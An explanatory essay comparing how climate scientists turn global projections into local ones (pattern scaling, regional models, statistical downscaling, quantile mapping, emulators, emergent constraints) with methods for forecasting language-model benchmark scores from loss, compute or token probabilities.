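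In both fields, the relationship between the average and local results roughly holds under some changes but not others. A climate scientist can usually apply one climate model's temperature pattern to a new emissions scenario, but should not expect it to match another model's. An AI developer can usually apply a loss-to-score curve to a larger model or a different architecture, but needs a new curve after changing the training data.

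Local results vary for different reasons in the two cases. Climate models disagree because they are imperfect descriptions of one Earth, so averaging their patterns is a sensible way to estimate its one true response. Two language models trained on different text really do have different abilities at the same loss, so an average of their curves might describe neither. But the developer can choose a dataset and measure its curve with small models, provided the task isn't too hard for them.

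### Aerosols and the mix of training text

Pattern scaling also fails in some places when the forcing changes. In a test described by CLEX, an Australian research centre for climate extremes, King and colleagues simulated the climate at 1.5 °C and 2 °C of global warming. They then scaled up the 1.5 °C results and compared them with the 2 °C simulations. On average across the climate models, the two agreed closely in most regions. The exceptions included the North Pacific, the north-west Atlantic, north-west Africa and China.

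King and colleagues looked more closely at East Asia, which warmed more in the simulations than in the scaled pattern. The main cause appeared to be lower aerosol emissions in the region, which pattern scaling can't take into account.

Aerosols are in some ways a better counterpart to training data than the choice of climate model, because aerosols and training data are both unevenly distributed inputs. If a developer replaces 2% of a dataset's general web text with mathematics, the overall loss may hardly change, but the model could become much better at mathematical problems. Similarly, a cut in East Asian aerosols can warm East Asia considerably while raising the global mean temperature only slightly.

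Adding greenhouse gases is like making a model larger or training it on more of the same text. As these gases increase, the relation between global and local temperature stays fairly stable.

### Heat waves in southern Europe

A pattern can also be accurate enough to map average warming but not to guide an engineer or a health service. In *Robustness of pattern scaled climate change scenarios for adaptation decision support*, Lopez, Suckling and Smith (2014) tested pattern scaling on the risk of heat waves in southern Europe. They treated a large ensemble of climate simulations as if it sampled the full range of variability, and checked how well the method reproduced the ensemble's results. The errors could be large enough to rule out pattern scaling for quantitative decisions.

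This is consistent with the finding that many hot extremes rise almost linearly with global warming, because the temperature of the hottest day can rise almost linearly while the chance of exceeding a fixed limit does not. Suppose a region's average summer temperature varies from year to year along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 °C, and a summer causes serious harm if it is at least 4 °C hotter than today's average.

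| Future climate of the region | Chance of a harmful summer |
|---|---|
| 1.5 °C warmer, same variability | 0.6% |
| 1.8 °C warmer, same variability | 1.4% |
| 1.5 °C warmer, standard deviation of 1.2 °C | 1.9% |

If the scaled pattern gives 1.5 °C of warming for a region but the true warming is 1.8 °C, the region's risk is more than twice what was expected. If the average is right but summers become more variable, the risk triples. The pattern is linear in both cases, but the threshold makes the risk rise nonlinearly, much as a score does when the loss falls.

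Lopez and colleagues therefore want anyone who supplies scaled projections to show that the method is adequate for the particular decision, not just restate its assumptions. The same standard could reasonably apply to a developer who uses a loss-to-score curve, especially where the curve is steep.

### Equal loss with unequal ability

Du and colleagues' curves came from ordinary training. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) found that models with equal loss can differ in ability. They trained models to fill in masked tokens in artificial text. In one dataset, a random grammar generated the sentences, so they could calculate the lowest possible loss, 3.196. They tested how well a simple classifier could identify hidden parts of the grammar from a model's internal values.

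| Model | Pretraining loss | Accuracy on task A | Accuracy on task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training designed to harm the tasks | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The second model had the same architecture as the first but was also trained to do worse at the tasks without raising its loss. The lookup table is an imaginary model that gives every token exactly the right probability. It has the lowest loss of the three but the worst results, because a model can give the right probabilities without representing the grammar internally in a form that a simple classifier can use.

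Models with more than 9 million parameters had almost the same loss, but accuracy on one task rose from 40.4% to 50.5% as model size increased. Some models also kept improving at a task after their loss had stopped falling.

Liu and colleagues attribute these differences to flatness. A model is flat if small changes to its parameters hardly raise the loss. They proved, under some assumptions, that the randomness of ordinary training keeps making a model flatter after the loss has reached its minimum. In their experiments, flatter models did better on the tasks, and larger models were flatter.

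Du and colleagues reply that this theory applies only when models are close to the lowest possible loss, and that large language models are far from it. The figures support this. The normally trained model in the table is 0.008 above the minimum, while Chinchilla was about 0.16 to 0.25 nats above the loss of a perfect predictor, according to estimates from its scaling law. The tests also differed, since Du and colleagues gave their models written prompts and didn't train a classifier or adjust the models for each task.

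Liu's experiments show that a low loss doesn't guarantee ability, but Du's show that the two are reliably correlated under common conditions. A forecaster can rely on that correlation as long as the training method stays similar. It could weaken if developers got much closer to the lowest possible loss or adopted a method that reached the same loss in a different way.

### Lower loss with worse results

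Chemical language models provide an example with real data. They learn from molecules written as strings of symbols, and researchers then adapt them to predict properties such as toxicity. In *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, Sagawa and Kojima (2026) trained models with 60,000 to 204 million parameters on up to 42.4 billion tokens and tested them on 36 tasks. They increased model size, the amount of data and the length of training separately. Pretraining loss fell in every case, but the task results depended on which of the three they had increased.

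| What increased | Effect on task results |
|---|---|
| Model size | Mostly better |
| Amount of data | Usually better up to 2.7 billion tokens, then little gain or some decline |
| Length of training | Early gains, then a plateau or a decline |

The third experiment followed one model with 4.87 million parameters through four passes over the data. Its task results peaked before the first pass ended. When Sagawa and Kojima adjusted the whole model for each task, the results levelled off early. When they left the model unchanged and trained only a simple output layer, 26 of the 36 tasks showed a negative correlation, meaning that results tended to worsen as the loss fell.

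The model's loss on the molecules used in the tasks also kept falling, so unfamiliar molecules don't explain the decline. The model became better at filling in these molecules' missing symbols, but its internal values became less useful for predicting their properties. It also kept moving into flatter regions while its task results levelled off or declined, which is the opposite of what Liu's explanation would suggest.

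These results don't apply directly to large models such as Chinchilla. A single pass gave the chemical model about 8,700 tokens per parameter, versus Chinchilla's 20, so it had probably learned most of what a model its size could. Predicting a missing symbol may also have little to do with some of the properties, many of which come from quantum chemistry. But the study shows that forecasters have to check the link between loss and results in each field. Sagawa and Kojima recommend testing saved versions of a model on a small sample from the intended task during pretraining, and using the results to decide when to stop.

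## How do climate scientists derive local projections from global models?

Pattern scaling starts from a single number, the global mean temperature. Most downscaling methods instead work out local conditions from a global climate model's daily simulations of pressure, humidity, temperature and wind in every grid cell and at many heights.

Most downscaling methods need maps of conditions such as air pressure, because very different weather can occur at the same global mean temperature. A method that uses a pressure map can distinguish a stormy day in Wales from a clear one even when the global mean is the same on both. A developer who knows only a language model's pretraining loss has no such map. To borrow most of these methods, the developer would need a substitute, such as separate losses on many kinds of text.

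Benestad (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and downscaling global climate model future projections*, reserves the term "downscaling" for methods that use the link between large-scale and local conditions. This definition excludes interpolation, which only fills in values between grid points, and bias correction, which adjusts a model's output so that its statistics resemble observed ones. In practice, many people still use bias correction to get local projections.

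### A regional model inside a global one

The most direct method is to run a second physical model, with smaller grid cells, over the region of interest. The global model supplies the weather at the region's edges, and the regional model calculates what happens inside.

The UK's projections use two such steps. *Machine learning emulation of precipitation from km-scale UK regional climate simulations* (Addison, Kendon and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Met Office, the national weather service, started with a global model with 60 km cells. Its output drove a model of Europe with 12 km cells, which then drove a model of the UK with 2.2 km cells. Cells that small let the model simulate thunderstorms directly instead of approximating them with a formula, and the resulting projections show substantially larger changes in the intensity of summer rain than those from coarser models.

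However, the fine model requires a lot of computing. Simulating 20 years takes six months on several hundred processors. The Met Office's initial release covered three 20-year periods between 1981 and 2080, with 12 runs for each period and a single scenario, with high emissions. Driving the fine model with other countries' global models is also technically difficult, so the runs cover only part of the uncertainty about the region's future.

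### Learning from local records

Statistical downscaling replaces the regional model with a relation learned from data. AIhub's *Generating physically consistent local scale climate change projections* (2024) gives the example of a fruit farmer in a Spanish village, who gets no specific information from a climate model with cells hundreds of kilometres wide. A researcher can fit a statistical relation between past large-scale weather and records from a station near the village, then apply it to simulated future weather.

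For example, local records might show that a town on a west coast gets rain on 60% of days with westerly winds and 20% of days with easterly winds. If each kind of wind blows half the time, 40% of days are wet. If a global model projects that westerlies will blow 60% of the time, the same rain rates imply that 44% of days will be wet (0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 20%).

Most statistical methods predict the weather for each day in turn. Benestad prefers to predict its statistics directly, because it is easier to estimate how often a place gets rain than whether it will rain there on a given day. He describes daily rainfall with two numbers, the share of days that are wet and the average amount on a wet day. Together with an assumed shape for the distribution, these also give the frequency of heavy rain. For example, if wet-day amounts follow an exponential curve:

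chance of more than *x* mm on any day = share of wet days × *e*^(−*x*/average wet-day amount)

Suppose 40% of days are wet and the average wet day brings 8 mm of rain. The chance of more than 40 mm on any given day is 0.4 × *e*^(−5), or about 0.27%, which is roughly one day a year. If the average rises to 9 mm, the chance becomes 0.47%, or about 1.7 days a year. A modest increase in the average therefore makes heavy rain much more frequent.

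Researchers learn the relation from observed weather maps but apply it to simulated ones, which may differ systematically. To address this, Benestad analyses both sets of maps together and extracts a few patterns that occur in both, typically seven. According to Benestad, a well-designed method can process more than 1,000 global simulations in a few hours on a laptop.

### Quantile mapping

Bias correction needs only a model's output for one variable, such as rainfall, and observations of the same variable. The simplest version subtracts the model's average error. Quantile mapping corrects each part of the distribution separately, so heavy rain can get a different correction from drizzle. The procedure has three steps:

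1. Sort the simulated values for a past period from lowest to highest, and do the same with the observed values.
2. Pair the values that have the same rank.
3. Replace each value in the simulation of the future with the observed value paired with it.

The table applies this to five days of invented rainfall, in millimetres. Real applications use thousands of days and need an extra rule for values outside the past range.

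| Rank | Simulated past | Observed past | Simulated future | Corrected future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driest day | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Second | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Third | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Fourth | 8 | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| Wettest day | 15 | 25 | 15 | 25 |
| Total | 30 | 38 | 37 | 53 |

The correction removes the drizzle on the first two days, a common fault of climate models, and makes the heavy rain heavier. It also raises the projected increase in rainfall from the model's 23% (37/30) to 39% (53/38).

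Some researchers argue that such an alteration may improve a faulty projection. Maraun, Shepherd and colleagues (2017), in *Towards process-informed bias correction of climate change simulations*, reply that statistics alone can't show whether it does. Quantile mapping derives its corrections mostly from day-to-day differences, but the same value can occur in different weather as the climate warms. A temperature of 25 °C might occur on a rare sunny day now but on an overcast, rainy day in the future, and the model's error may differ between the two.

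In a detailed regional model of California's mountains, for example, high ground warms more than low ground as snow disappears. A global model's terrain is so coarse that it produces a smooth pattern of warming instead. Quantile mapping changes this pattern without adding the effect of the snow. Other bias correction methods, which preserve the model's projected change, would keep the smooth pattern. Maraun and colleagues therefore recommend preserving the change only if the model's projection is credible, and otherwise judging each case by the physical processes involved.

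Quantile mapping also produces plausible values from irrelevant input. Maraun and colleagues used it with observed rainfall in central Europe to "correct" simulated temperatures in the Southern Ocean, and the resulting rainfall map looked reasonable. Matching the distribution also doesn't fix the timing of events. One global model did not concentrate Peru's extreme rainfall in El Niño years, and after the correction the heavy rain still came in the wrong years.

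### Imitating a regional model

A machine-learned emulator is a statistical model trained to imitate a physical one. Addison and colleagues built one for rainfall over England and Wales. For each day, its input is 13 maps on the global model's 60 km grid. One shows air pressure at sea level, and the others show temperature, humidity and the rotation of the air at four heights. They left out the global model's own rainfall because it isn't realistic enough.

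The emulator is a diffusion model, the same kind of neural network that many image generators use. During training, the researchers add random noise to rainfall maps from the 2.2 km model, and the network learns to remove the noise using the 13 weather maps. To produce a new map of one day's rainfall, with 8.8 km cells, the network starts from pure noise and removes it in 1,000 steps.

Addison and colleagues averaged the regional model's weather over 60 km cells and used the result as the training input. They did not train on the global model's maps because the two models often put a weather front in different places on the same day, so pairing their maps would have taught the network false relations. When they later switched to the global model's maps, they first adjusted each variable's mean and spread to match the training input.

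Training the emulator took 41 hours on one ordinary graphics processor. It can produce 20 years of daily rainfall in 11 to 12 hours, while the regional model takes six months.

The emulator gives a different rainfall map each time, since showers can form in various places under the same large-scale weather. This randomness makes the extremes more realistic. A second network, trained to give a single best estimate, predicted average rainfall over the whole area about as well. But it produced too few local totals above about 30 mm a day, because if a heavy shower could fall on either of two towns, the best single estimate is moderate rain on both. The emulator matched the regional model's rainfall distribution up to more than 200 mm a day.

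The emulator was less accurate for changes over time. The table compares the changes it projected between 1981–2000 and 2061–2080 with those from the regional model. "Heavy rain" is the daily amount that only one day in a thousand exceeds in that season.

| Quantity | Regional model | Emulator |
|---|---|---|
| Average winter rainfall | +23% | +17% |
| Average summer rainfall | −40% | −39% |
| Heavy rain in winter | +28% | +20% |
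| Heavy rain in summer | +12.5% | +1.5% |

The trained model reproduced the summer drying almost exactly but missed about a quarter of the increase in winter rainfall (95% confidence interval 10 to 41%) and most of the increase in heavy summer rain. Addison and colleagues suggest this may be because climate change accounts for little of the day-to-day variation in rainfall, so a training method that scores each day separately does little to correct an error in the long-term change.

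### An emulator that starts from global temperature

One recent emulator does start from the global mean. Bouabid, Souza and Ferrari (2025), in *Score-based generative emulation of impact-relevant Earth system model outputs*, use this sequence:

1. A simple climate model calculates global mean temperature from a path of emissions.
2. Pattern scaling turns that temperature into a map of expected warming, with a separate pattern for each calendar month.
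3. A diffusion model uses the map to generate possible monthly maps of temperature, rainfall, humidity and wind speed.

The third step adds the internal variability that pattern scaling leaves out. For a single global temperature, the emulator can generate a thousand different Julys, so a user gets probabilities as well as an average. It generates each July's four maps together and largely preserves the relations between them, such as whether hot months tend to be dry.

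The method relies on an approximation:

probability of a map, given all past forcing ≈ probability of the map, given today's global temperature

This approach assumes that equal global warming produces the same distribution of local results. Bouabid and colleagues call this an oversimplification because it ignores regional aerosols and any lasting effects of earlier warming. For example, a world that has cooled back to 1.5 °C might differ from one that has just reached it for the first time.

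They trained separate emulators for three climate models, using runs with low and very high emissions, and tested them on two scenarios with emissions in between. To measure the mismatch in each region, they calculated how far the emulator's distribution would have to move to match the climate model's, and divided this distance by the typical size of natural fluctuations. For example, if the emulator is 0.3 °C too warm throughout and temperatures typically vary by 1 °C, the ratio is 0.3. They counted values below 0.5 as a good match, and most were well below that.

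The emulator was less accurate where very dry months alternate with very wet ones, and it underestimated late-century Arctic warming for two of the three climate models. Errors in the most extreme values were mostly within 10%, but were larger for rainfall. Even an error with a ratio below 0.5 can matter for rare events such as heat waves.

The emulator can generate a month of maps in about a second on a mid-range graphics processor, without rerunning the global model. But its output has the same coarse cells as the original climate model, 1 to 2 degrees wide, or roughly 110 to 220 km at the equator. Many impact studies need daily data and cells of half a degree or less, so the emulator's maps still need downscaling.

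Of these methods, this one most resembles predicting task scores from pretraining loss, because a single average determines the whole result. It works only because the researchers already had complete maps from more than 40 runs of each climate model. A developer copying it would likewise need many trained language models with known task scores.

### Emergent constraints

Climate scientists can also use differences between models to decide which projections are more credible. One way is to use an emergent constraint, which is a relation, across many climate models, between something observable today and a future change. It can narrow the range of a local projection, but it doesn't produce a local map.

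*Using the current seasonal cycle to constrain snow albedo feedback* (Hall and Qu, 2006) is the standard example. Albedo is the share of sunlight a surface reflects, and the feedback is the extra warming that follows when melting snow exposes darker ground. The feedback's strength varied by a factor of three between the climate models of the time, which contributed to their disagreement about future warming over northern land.

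The same feedback operates every spring, when the land warms and the snow retreats. Hall and Qu found that its strength in spring was almost perfectly correlated across models with its strength under climate change. Suppose, with invented numbers, that northern land loses between 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points of albedo per degree of spring warming, depending on the model, and that each model has about the same figure for future warming. If satellites measure a loss of 1.1 points per degree in spring, the models near 0.5 and 1.5 become less credible, and scientists can already narrow the range for the future feedback.

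*Using models and satellite observations to evaluate the strength of snow albedo* (Fletcher, Zhao and colleagues, 2012) also reports that the seasonal feedback predicts the future one well across a set of models. The physical reason is that both in spring and under long-term warming, bare ground replaces bright snow, and the remaining snow reflects less as it warms.

Other relations may arise by chance. A climate model has thousands of features that a researcher could compare with a future change. If 100 of them are unrelated to that change, about five will still pass the usual 5% test of statistical significance.

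Related models make the problem worse, since research centres often share code. For example, twelve climate models might come from two families. Six share a soil formula that makes Spain too dry and a cloud formula that leads to strong global warming, while the other six have different versions of both. Dry soil in Spain would then correlate with strong warming across the twelve models, even if the soil has no effect on the warming. Although there are twelve models, they provide only two independent cases, and a straight line can be drawn through any two points.

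Maraun and colleagues therefore trust an emergent constraint only if robust physics supports the statistical relation. They recommend looking for more such constraints at regional scale, for instance a relation between models' errors in the position of storms and their projected changes in regional rainfall.

### Errors from the global model

Hall (2014), in *Projecting regional change*, notes that researchers now routinely downscale global projections from grid cells of about 100 km to cells as small as a few hundred metres. The finer grid doesn't correct errors in the global model. Like Shepherd, Hall warns that the results are more credible where they come from warming than where they come from changes in circulation.

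Tests of the UK's regional model indicate the size of these inherited errors. When a reconstruction of real past weather drove the model, its average winter rainfall was typically wrong by 14.6%. When the global model drove it, the error rose to 25.7%. The difference was much smaller in summer (14.5% and 15.6%), when more of the rain comes from local showers.

Bias correction can turn an inherited error into a misleading projection. Maraun and colleagues examined a global model that placed western Europe's winter rain about 20 degrees of latitude too far south. The model projected that the rain would move north, but correcting the averages made it appear to move south. The table reproduces the effect with invented figures, in millimetres a day.

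| Latitude | Model today | Observed today | Correction factor | Model future | Corrected future |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55° N | 2 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| 45° N | 5 | 6 | 1.2 | 8 | 9.6 |
| 35° N | 9 | 3 | 0.33 | 7 | 2.3 |

The wettest latitude moves north from 35° to 45° in the model, but south from 55° to 45° in the corrected figures. This happens because the correction keeps the model's percentage change at every latitude, even though the model puts the rain belt in the wrong place. Maraun and colleagues recommend rejecting global models with such errors before any downscaling. The same correction preserved the northward shift in a model whose storms were closer to their real position.

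### Relations that may change

A statistical relation learned from the past may not hold in a warmer climate, even if the global model is perfect. In the invented coastal town, it rains on 60% of westerly days. If warmer seas raised that to 65%, the share of wet days would reach 47%, but the old relation would still give 44%.

Benestad thinks this problem is especially serious for machine learning. He compares it to training a forecasting system on winter rain and then using it in summer. A neural network for rainfall may have around a million adjustable parameters, so it can fit today's climate very closely, but that is weak evidence that it will be accurate in a warmer one. He also complains that researchers often compare their networks with weak statistical methods instead of the best ones.

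He does support some uses of machine learning. He accepts that emulators can accurately reproduce a regional model's future changes, as long as their training data include simulations of the future.

When Benestad repeated his warning in the RealClimate post *AI/ML climate magic?* (2026), a reader using the name "Data" replied that the problem is real but affects every current method of downscaling and modelling. Benestad's paper largely accepts this point, stating that poor data harm physical models as well as traditional statistics and machine learning, and that traditional statistics and machine learning should both be expected to do worse outside the conditions they were fitted to.

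The remaining disagreement is about how badly each method is affected. Benestad argues that a method with few parameters, built on statistical theory, needs less data and is more robust. His approach also lets the distribution of rainfall change instead of reproducing past days. These are good reasons to prefer simple methods when data are scarce, but his paper is a critical review and doesn't compare the methods in a changed climate. The link between pressure patterns and the number of wet days could also change, no matter how few parameters describe it.

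The UK emulator meets Benestad's condition, since its training data included simulations up to 2080, but it still missed a quarter of the increase in winter rainfall. Training on data from the future climate is therefore not always enough. Because those data have to come from a physical model, an emulator also learns that model's errors.

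## Which methods for predicting task scores resemble downscaling?

Most downscaling methods relate a global model's detailed maps to local conditions. A method for predicting task scores has a similar structure if it relates many measurements of a language model to results on one task. Having two stages, or moving from the general to the particular, is not enough. By this standard, the best-known method has little in common with downscaling, but some newer ones come closer.

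### Two steps through task loss

Meta made a two-step prediction for Llama 3, a family of language models it released in 2024. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes the procedure:

1. Train small models of various sizes at each of several compute budgets, and find the size with the lowest loss for each budget.
2. Fit a line that relates the compute of these best models to their task loss, the loss on the correct answers to a benchmark.
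3. Fit an S-shaped loss-to-score curve that turns task loss into accuracy.
4. Extend the line to the large model's compute, and read the expected score off the curve.

The small models were trained with at most 10²² arithmetic operations, while the largest Llama 3 model used 3,800 times as many. The forecast for ARC-Challenge, a benchmark of difficult science questions, was only slightly too low, but Meta showed no forecast for any other benchmark. Meta also used older Llama 2 models to fit its loss-to-score curve, although they had different training data and a different tokenizer. Changing the training data can shift such a curve considerably, but mixing the two groups of models did little visible harm here.

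*Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested a similar method on eight benchmarks. The researchers trained a "ladder" of 16 small models, using four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters and four amounts of text for each size. They used the ladder to predict the scores of two larger models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, trained on the same mixture of text. Training the ladder took about 1% of the compute used to train the two larger models.

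For the first step, they fitted the formula from Hoffmann's scaling law to task loss, with separate constants for each benchmark. For the second, they fitted a logistic curve to about 1,400 pairs of task loss and accuracy, many of them from models partway through training. They also tried replacing task loss with the loss on C4, the collection of general web text. The table gives the errors in percentage points for the 13-billion-parameter model.

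| Benchmark | Number of questions | Error using task loss | Error using loss on C4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | 0.3 | 2.6 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 2.1 | 4.7 |
| ARC-Easy | 2,376 | 9.9 | 1.7 |
| Social IQa | 1,954 | 1.6 | 4.7 |
| PIQA | 1,838 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1,221 | 3.5 | 5.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,172 | 11.1 | 2.5 |
| OpenBookQA | 500 | 3.8 | 5.1 |

Task loss did better on six of the eight benchmarks, but its average error was higher (4.2 points against a little over 3) because it failed on the two ARC tests. Bhagia and colleagues still recommend it, partly because MMLU and HellaSwag have many questions, which makes their scores less noisy. If a model answers half the questions correctly, the standard error of its score is about 2.2 points on a test with 500 questions and 0.4 points on one with 14,042. They also warn that loss on C4 may be a poor guide to tasks from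 other fields.

The errors of the two steps can add up. On ARC-Challenge, the first step overestimated the 7-billion-parameter model's task loss by 7%. The second step's accuracy prediction had a relative error of 7.6% when it used the true loss and 16.9% when it used the predicted loss.

Fluctuations in a small model's task loss can give a developer some warning of such failures. Bhagia and colleagues measured these fluctuations over the model's last ten saved versions and found that benchmarks with larger fluctuations tended to have larger prediction errors, with a correlation of 0.82.

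Because task loss leaves out the wrong options, the researchers also tried a measure that includes them. It improved the second step but made the overall predictions worse, with errors of 9 to 10 points on MMLU. On PIQA, a test with two options per question, this measure is 0.69 for a model that guesses and 0.65 for one that gets 83% right, so a tiny error in the first step becomes a large error in the score. A forecaster can use the information in the wrong options only by predicting them very precisely.

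The version with C4 loss resembles pattern scaling because it uses a fixed curve to convert one average into a local result. The version with task loss projects a local quantity directly from model size and the amount of text, without using the average, and then converts that quantity into a score. This is like projecting a valley's temperature from emissions and then estimating crop damage from the temperature. The second step is a damage formula rather than downscaling, so this version's resemblance to downscaling is mostly a matter of wording.

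### From compute straight to the score

If the errors of two steps add up, a forecaster might do better with one. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, fitted scores directly to compute. They worked at Apple and trained models with up to 17 billion parameters on up to 350 billion tokens. For models with 20 tokens per parameter, they used this formula:

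−ln *Q* = *A*/*C*^α

*C* is the compute, *A* and α are fitted constants, and *Q* is the score, from 0 to 1. On multiple-choice tests, the score is first rescaled so that guessing counts as 0. Suppose a model gets 62.5% on a test with four options. Guessing yields 25%, so the model has covered half the distance from 25% to 100%, and *Q* is 0.5. The table uses an invented α of 0.2.

| Compute | −ln *Q* | *Q* | Score on the test |
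|---|---|---|---|
| Starting level | 0.693 | 0.50 | 62.5% |
| 10 times as much | 0.437 | 0.65 | 73.4% |
| 100 times as much | 0.276 | 0.76 | 81.9% |

Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula to smaller training runs and tested it on runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. Its average error was 2.0% of the score, compared with 6.4% and 6.7% for two-step methods. In a separate breakdown by benchmark, the formula's average error was 2.0 percentage points, and its largest was 5.6 points, on GSM8K, a set of math word problems.

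Bhagia and colleagues had also tried predicting scores in a single step, and found it less reliable. It did worse on four of their eight benchmarks, and for CommonsenseQA the fitted formula did not depend on model size. But they fitted seven constants to 16 finished models, whereas the Apple team fitted two constants to many more runs. The Apple team also kept the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed. When they let it vary and used a formula with four constants, the error on their test runs was 6.4%.

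The extrapolation distances also differ. The target models in the ladder experiment used about 80 and 200 times as much compute as its largest small model. The Apple results show that a direct fit can beat a two-step method over a short distance with plenty of data, but they don't settle which is better for forecasting a model with 100 times as much compute.

Krajewski and colleagues also report that the direct method extrapolates reliably only above a certain amount of compute, which differs between tasks. They fitted the curve only to models that scored at least 5 points above guessing. When they trained models only on C4, the formula still worked for general questions, but scores on code and mathematics stayed near chance. The climate counterpart of this method would be a line fitted to a town's temperature and past emissions, which may be accurate while conditions stay similar. It isn't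 downscaling, because it leaves out the large-scale climate.

Two extensions add conditions of use to the compute. The Apple team included the number of attempts at each programming problem in HumanEval:

ln(−ln *Q*) = ln *A* + α ln *C* + β ln *k* + δ ln *C* ln *k*

Here *k* is the number of attempts, *Q* is the chance that at least one succeeds, and α now has a negative sign. The last term lets extra attempts help strong models more than weak ones. The average error on test runs with more compute or more than 32 attempts was 2.8 points.

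Montgomery, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws*, predicted task scores from both compute and the length of the prompt. Their formula multiplies one term that rises with compute by another that rises as the prompt includes more worked examples. Including conditions of use, such as prompt length, can improve a forecast for one family of models without making it valid for another. The formula's average errors were between 0.7 and 3.7 points for the 12 versions of Llama 2 used to fit it, but it underestimated the common-sense reasoning score of Gemma-2-2B, a Google model not used in the fit, by 26 points.

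### NEUNEU and the individual tokens

An average loss doesn't show how a model's errors are distributed. Suppose one model gives each of two tokens a probability of 1/4, while another gives them 1/2 and 1/8. Both have an average loss of 2 bits per token, but the second model predicts the first token better and the second token worse. Over thousands of tokens, such differences might show what a model has learned.

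Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, built NEUNEU, a small neural network that uses this information to predict how a language model's task score will change over the rest of its training. Its inputs are the probabilities the language model currently gives to 256,000 tokens of web text, the model's past scores on the task, and the amount of compute between those scores.

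One part of the network compresses the token probabilities into a short list of numbers. A second part combines this list with the past scores to estimate the future score. This part produces five values, including one that the true score should exceed 90% of the time, so the user gets a range as well as a best estimate.

The researchers trained NEUNEU on 144 public training runs, covering six model sizes and 24 datasets, with results on 66 tasks. They tested it on runs with a new random seed, a new dataset or a new family of models. One of the test models was not a transformer, and another had 12 billion parameters, while the largest in NEUNEU's training data had 1 billion. For each test run, they gave NEUNEU the scores from the first 20% of the run, and it predicted the rest.

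The network's average error was 1.99 percentage points. Logistic loss-to-score curves had an error of 3.56 points, even though the researchers gave them the true future loss. The table compares these results with those of a version of the network that uses only past scores. The middle figure in the last row is an estimate based on the researchers' statement about how much each input contributed.

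| Benchmark | Logistic curve | Past scores only | NEUNEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 4.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | 3.2 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| MMLU | 3.6 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| BoolQ | 6.5 | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| All 66 tasks | 3.6 | about 2.1 | 2.0 |

About 90% of the improvement over logistic curves comes from the past scores and the flexible network, and only 10% from the token probabilities. When Hu and colleagues replaced the individual probabilities with their average, the network did no better than with past scores alone. Averaging therefore discards useful information, but only a little for most tasks.

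The logistic curves were also at a disadvantage. Each task had one curve for all 24 datasets, although models with different training data can have different scores at the same loss. NEUNEU can adjust to a new dataset because its input includes the model's earlier scores. A separate curve fitted to the dataset in question would be a stronger baseline.

NEUNEU's use of token probabilities resembles downscaling in structure. The probabilities describe the state of the whole system in detail, as a weather map does, and the network learns how that state relates to the score on a particular task. This is closest to an emulator trained on complete simulations. But most of NEUNEU's accuracy comes from extending the task's earlier scores, much as a forecaster might extend a town's own temperature record. It can't make a prediction before the large training run starts, which is when a developer has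 to decide whether to pay for the run.

Given the first 20% of two runs, the network correctly predicted which would have the higher final score 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the logistic curves. Its ranges meant to contain 80% of the true scores contained 77.6%.

### Following an expert's solution

NEUNEU measures the model on general web text, whatever the task. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) measures the model on solutions to the task, which can come from human experts or a strong language model. The model being tested reads each solution instead of producing its own, and at each token gives its probabilities for the next one.

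From these probabilities, the researchers calculate ten measures, such as the expert token's rank among all possible tokens, or whether it is among the model's top five. They average each measure along the solution in eight ways, giving more weight to rare tokens, for instance, or to places where the model is uncertain. This makes 80 combinations, each with the form:

measure for the solution = Σ (weight × value at each token) ÷ Σ weight

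The next table shows part of an invented solution. The value is 1 if the expert's token was the model's first choice, and the weight is higher for rarer words.

| Token in the solution | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|
| so | 0.2 | 1 |
| the | 0.1 | 1 |
| discriminant | 0.9 | 0 |
| vanishes | 0.8 | 1 |

The model predicted three of the four tokens, so the plain average is 75%. The weighted average is 55% (1.1/2.0) because the model missed the rarest word. A measure like this can show progress on a problem the model still gets wrong.

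Patel and colleagues first tried to rank 18 reasoning models on six difficult benchmarks, including competition mathematics, graduate-level science and competitive programming. They used four of the benchmarks to learn how to combine the 80 measures and tested the result on the other two, repeating this for every possible pair. They scored each method by its rank correlation, which is 1 if the predicted order is exactly right and 0 if it has no relation to the true order.

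| Basis for the ranking | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Loss on general web text | 0.36 |
| Loss along expert solutions, weighted by the expert's own probabilities | 0.33 |
| Best single measure | 0.54 |
| Best combination of three measures | 0.78 |
| Learned combination of all 80 | 0.81 |

In the second row, a weighted loss on expert solutions did no better than the loss on web text, so replacing web text with expert solutions isn't enough. The improvement came from choosing other measures and combining them. But the choice also depends on scores from related benchmarks, and no single measure was best everywhere.

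In the second test, the researchers used models with 4 to 90 million parameters to predict which of 25 training datasets would produce the best model with 1 billion parameters. Their best measure ranked more than 85% of dataset pairs correctly, using about 1/100,000 of the large model's compute. Testing small models on the actual benchmarks would take about 10,000 times as much compute to do as well. However, the researchers picked this measure from the 80 after seeing the results, so its accuracy would probably be somewhat lower in a new case.

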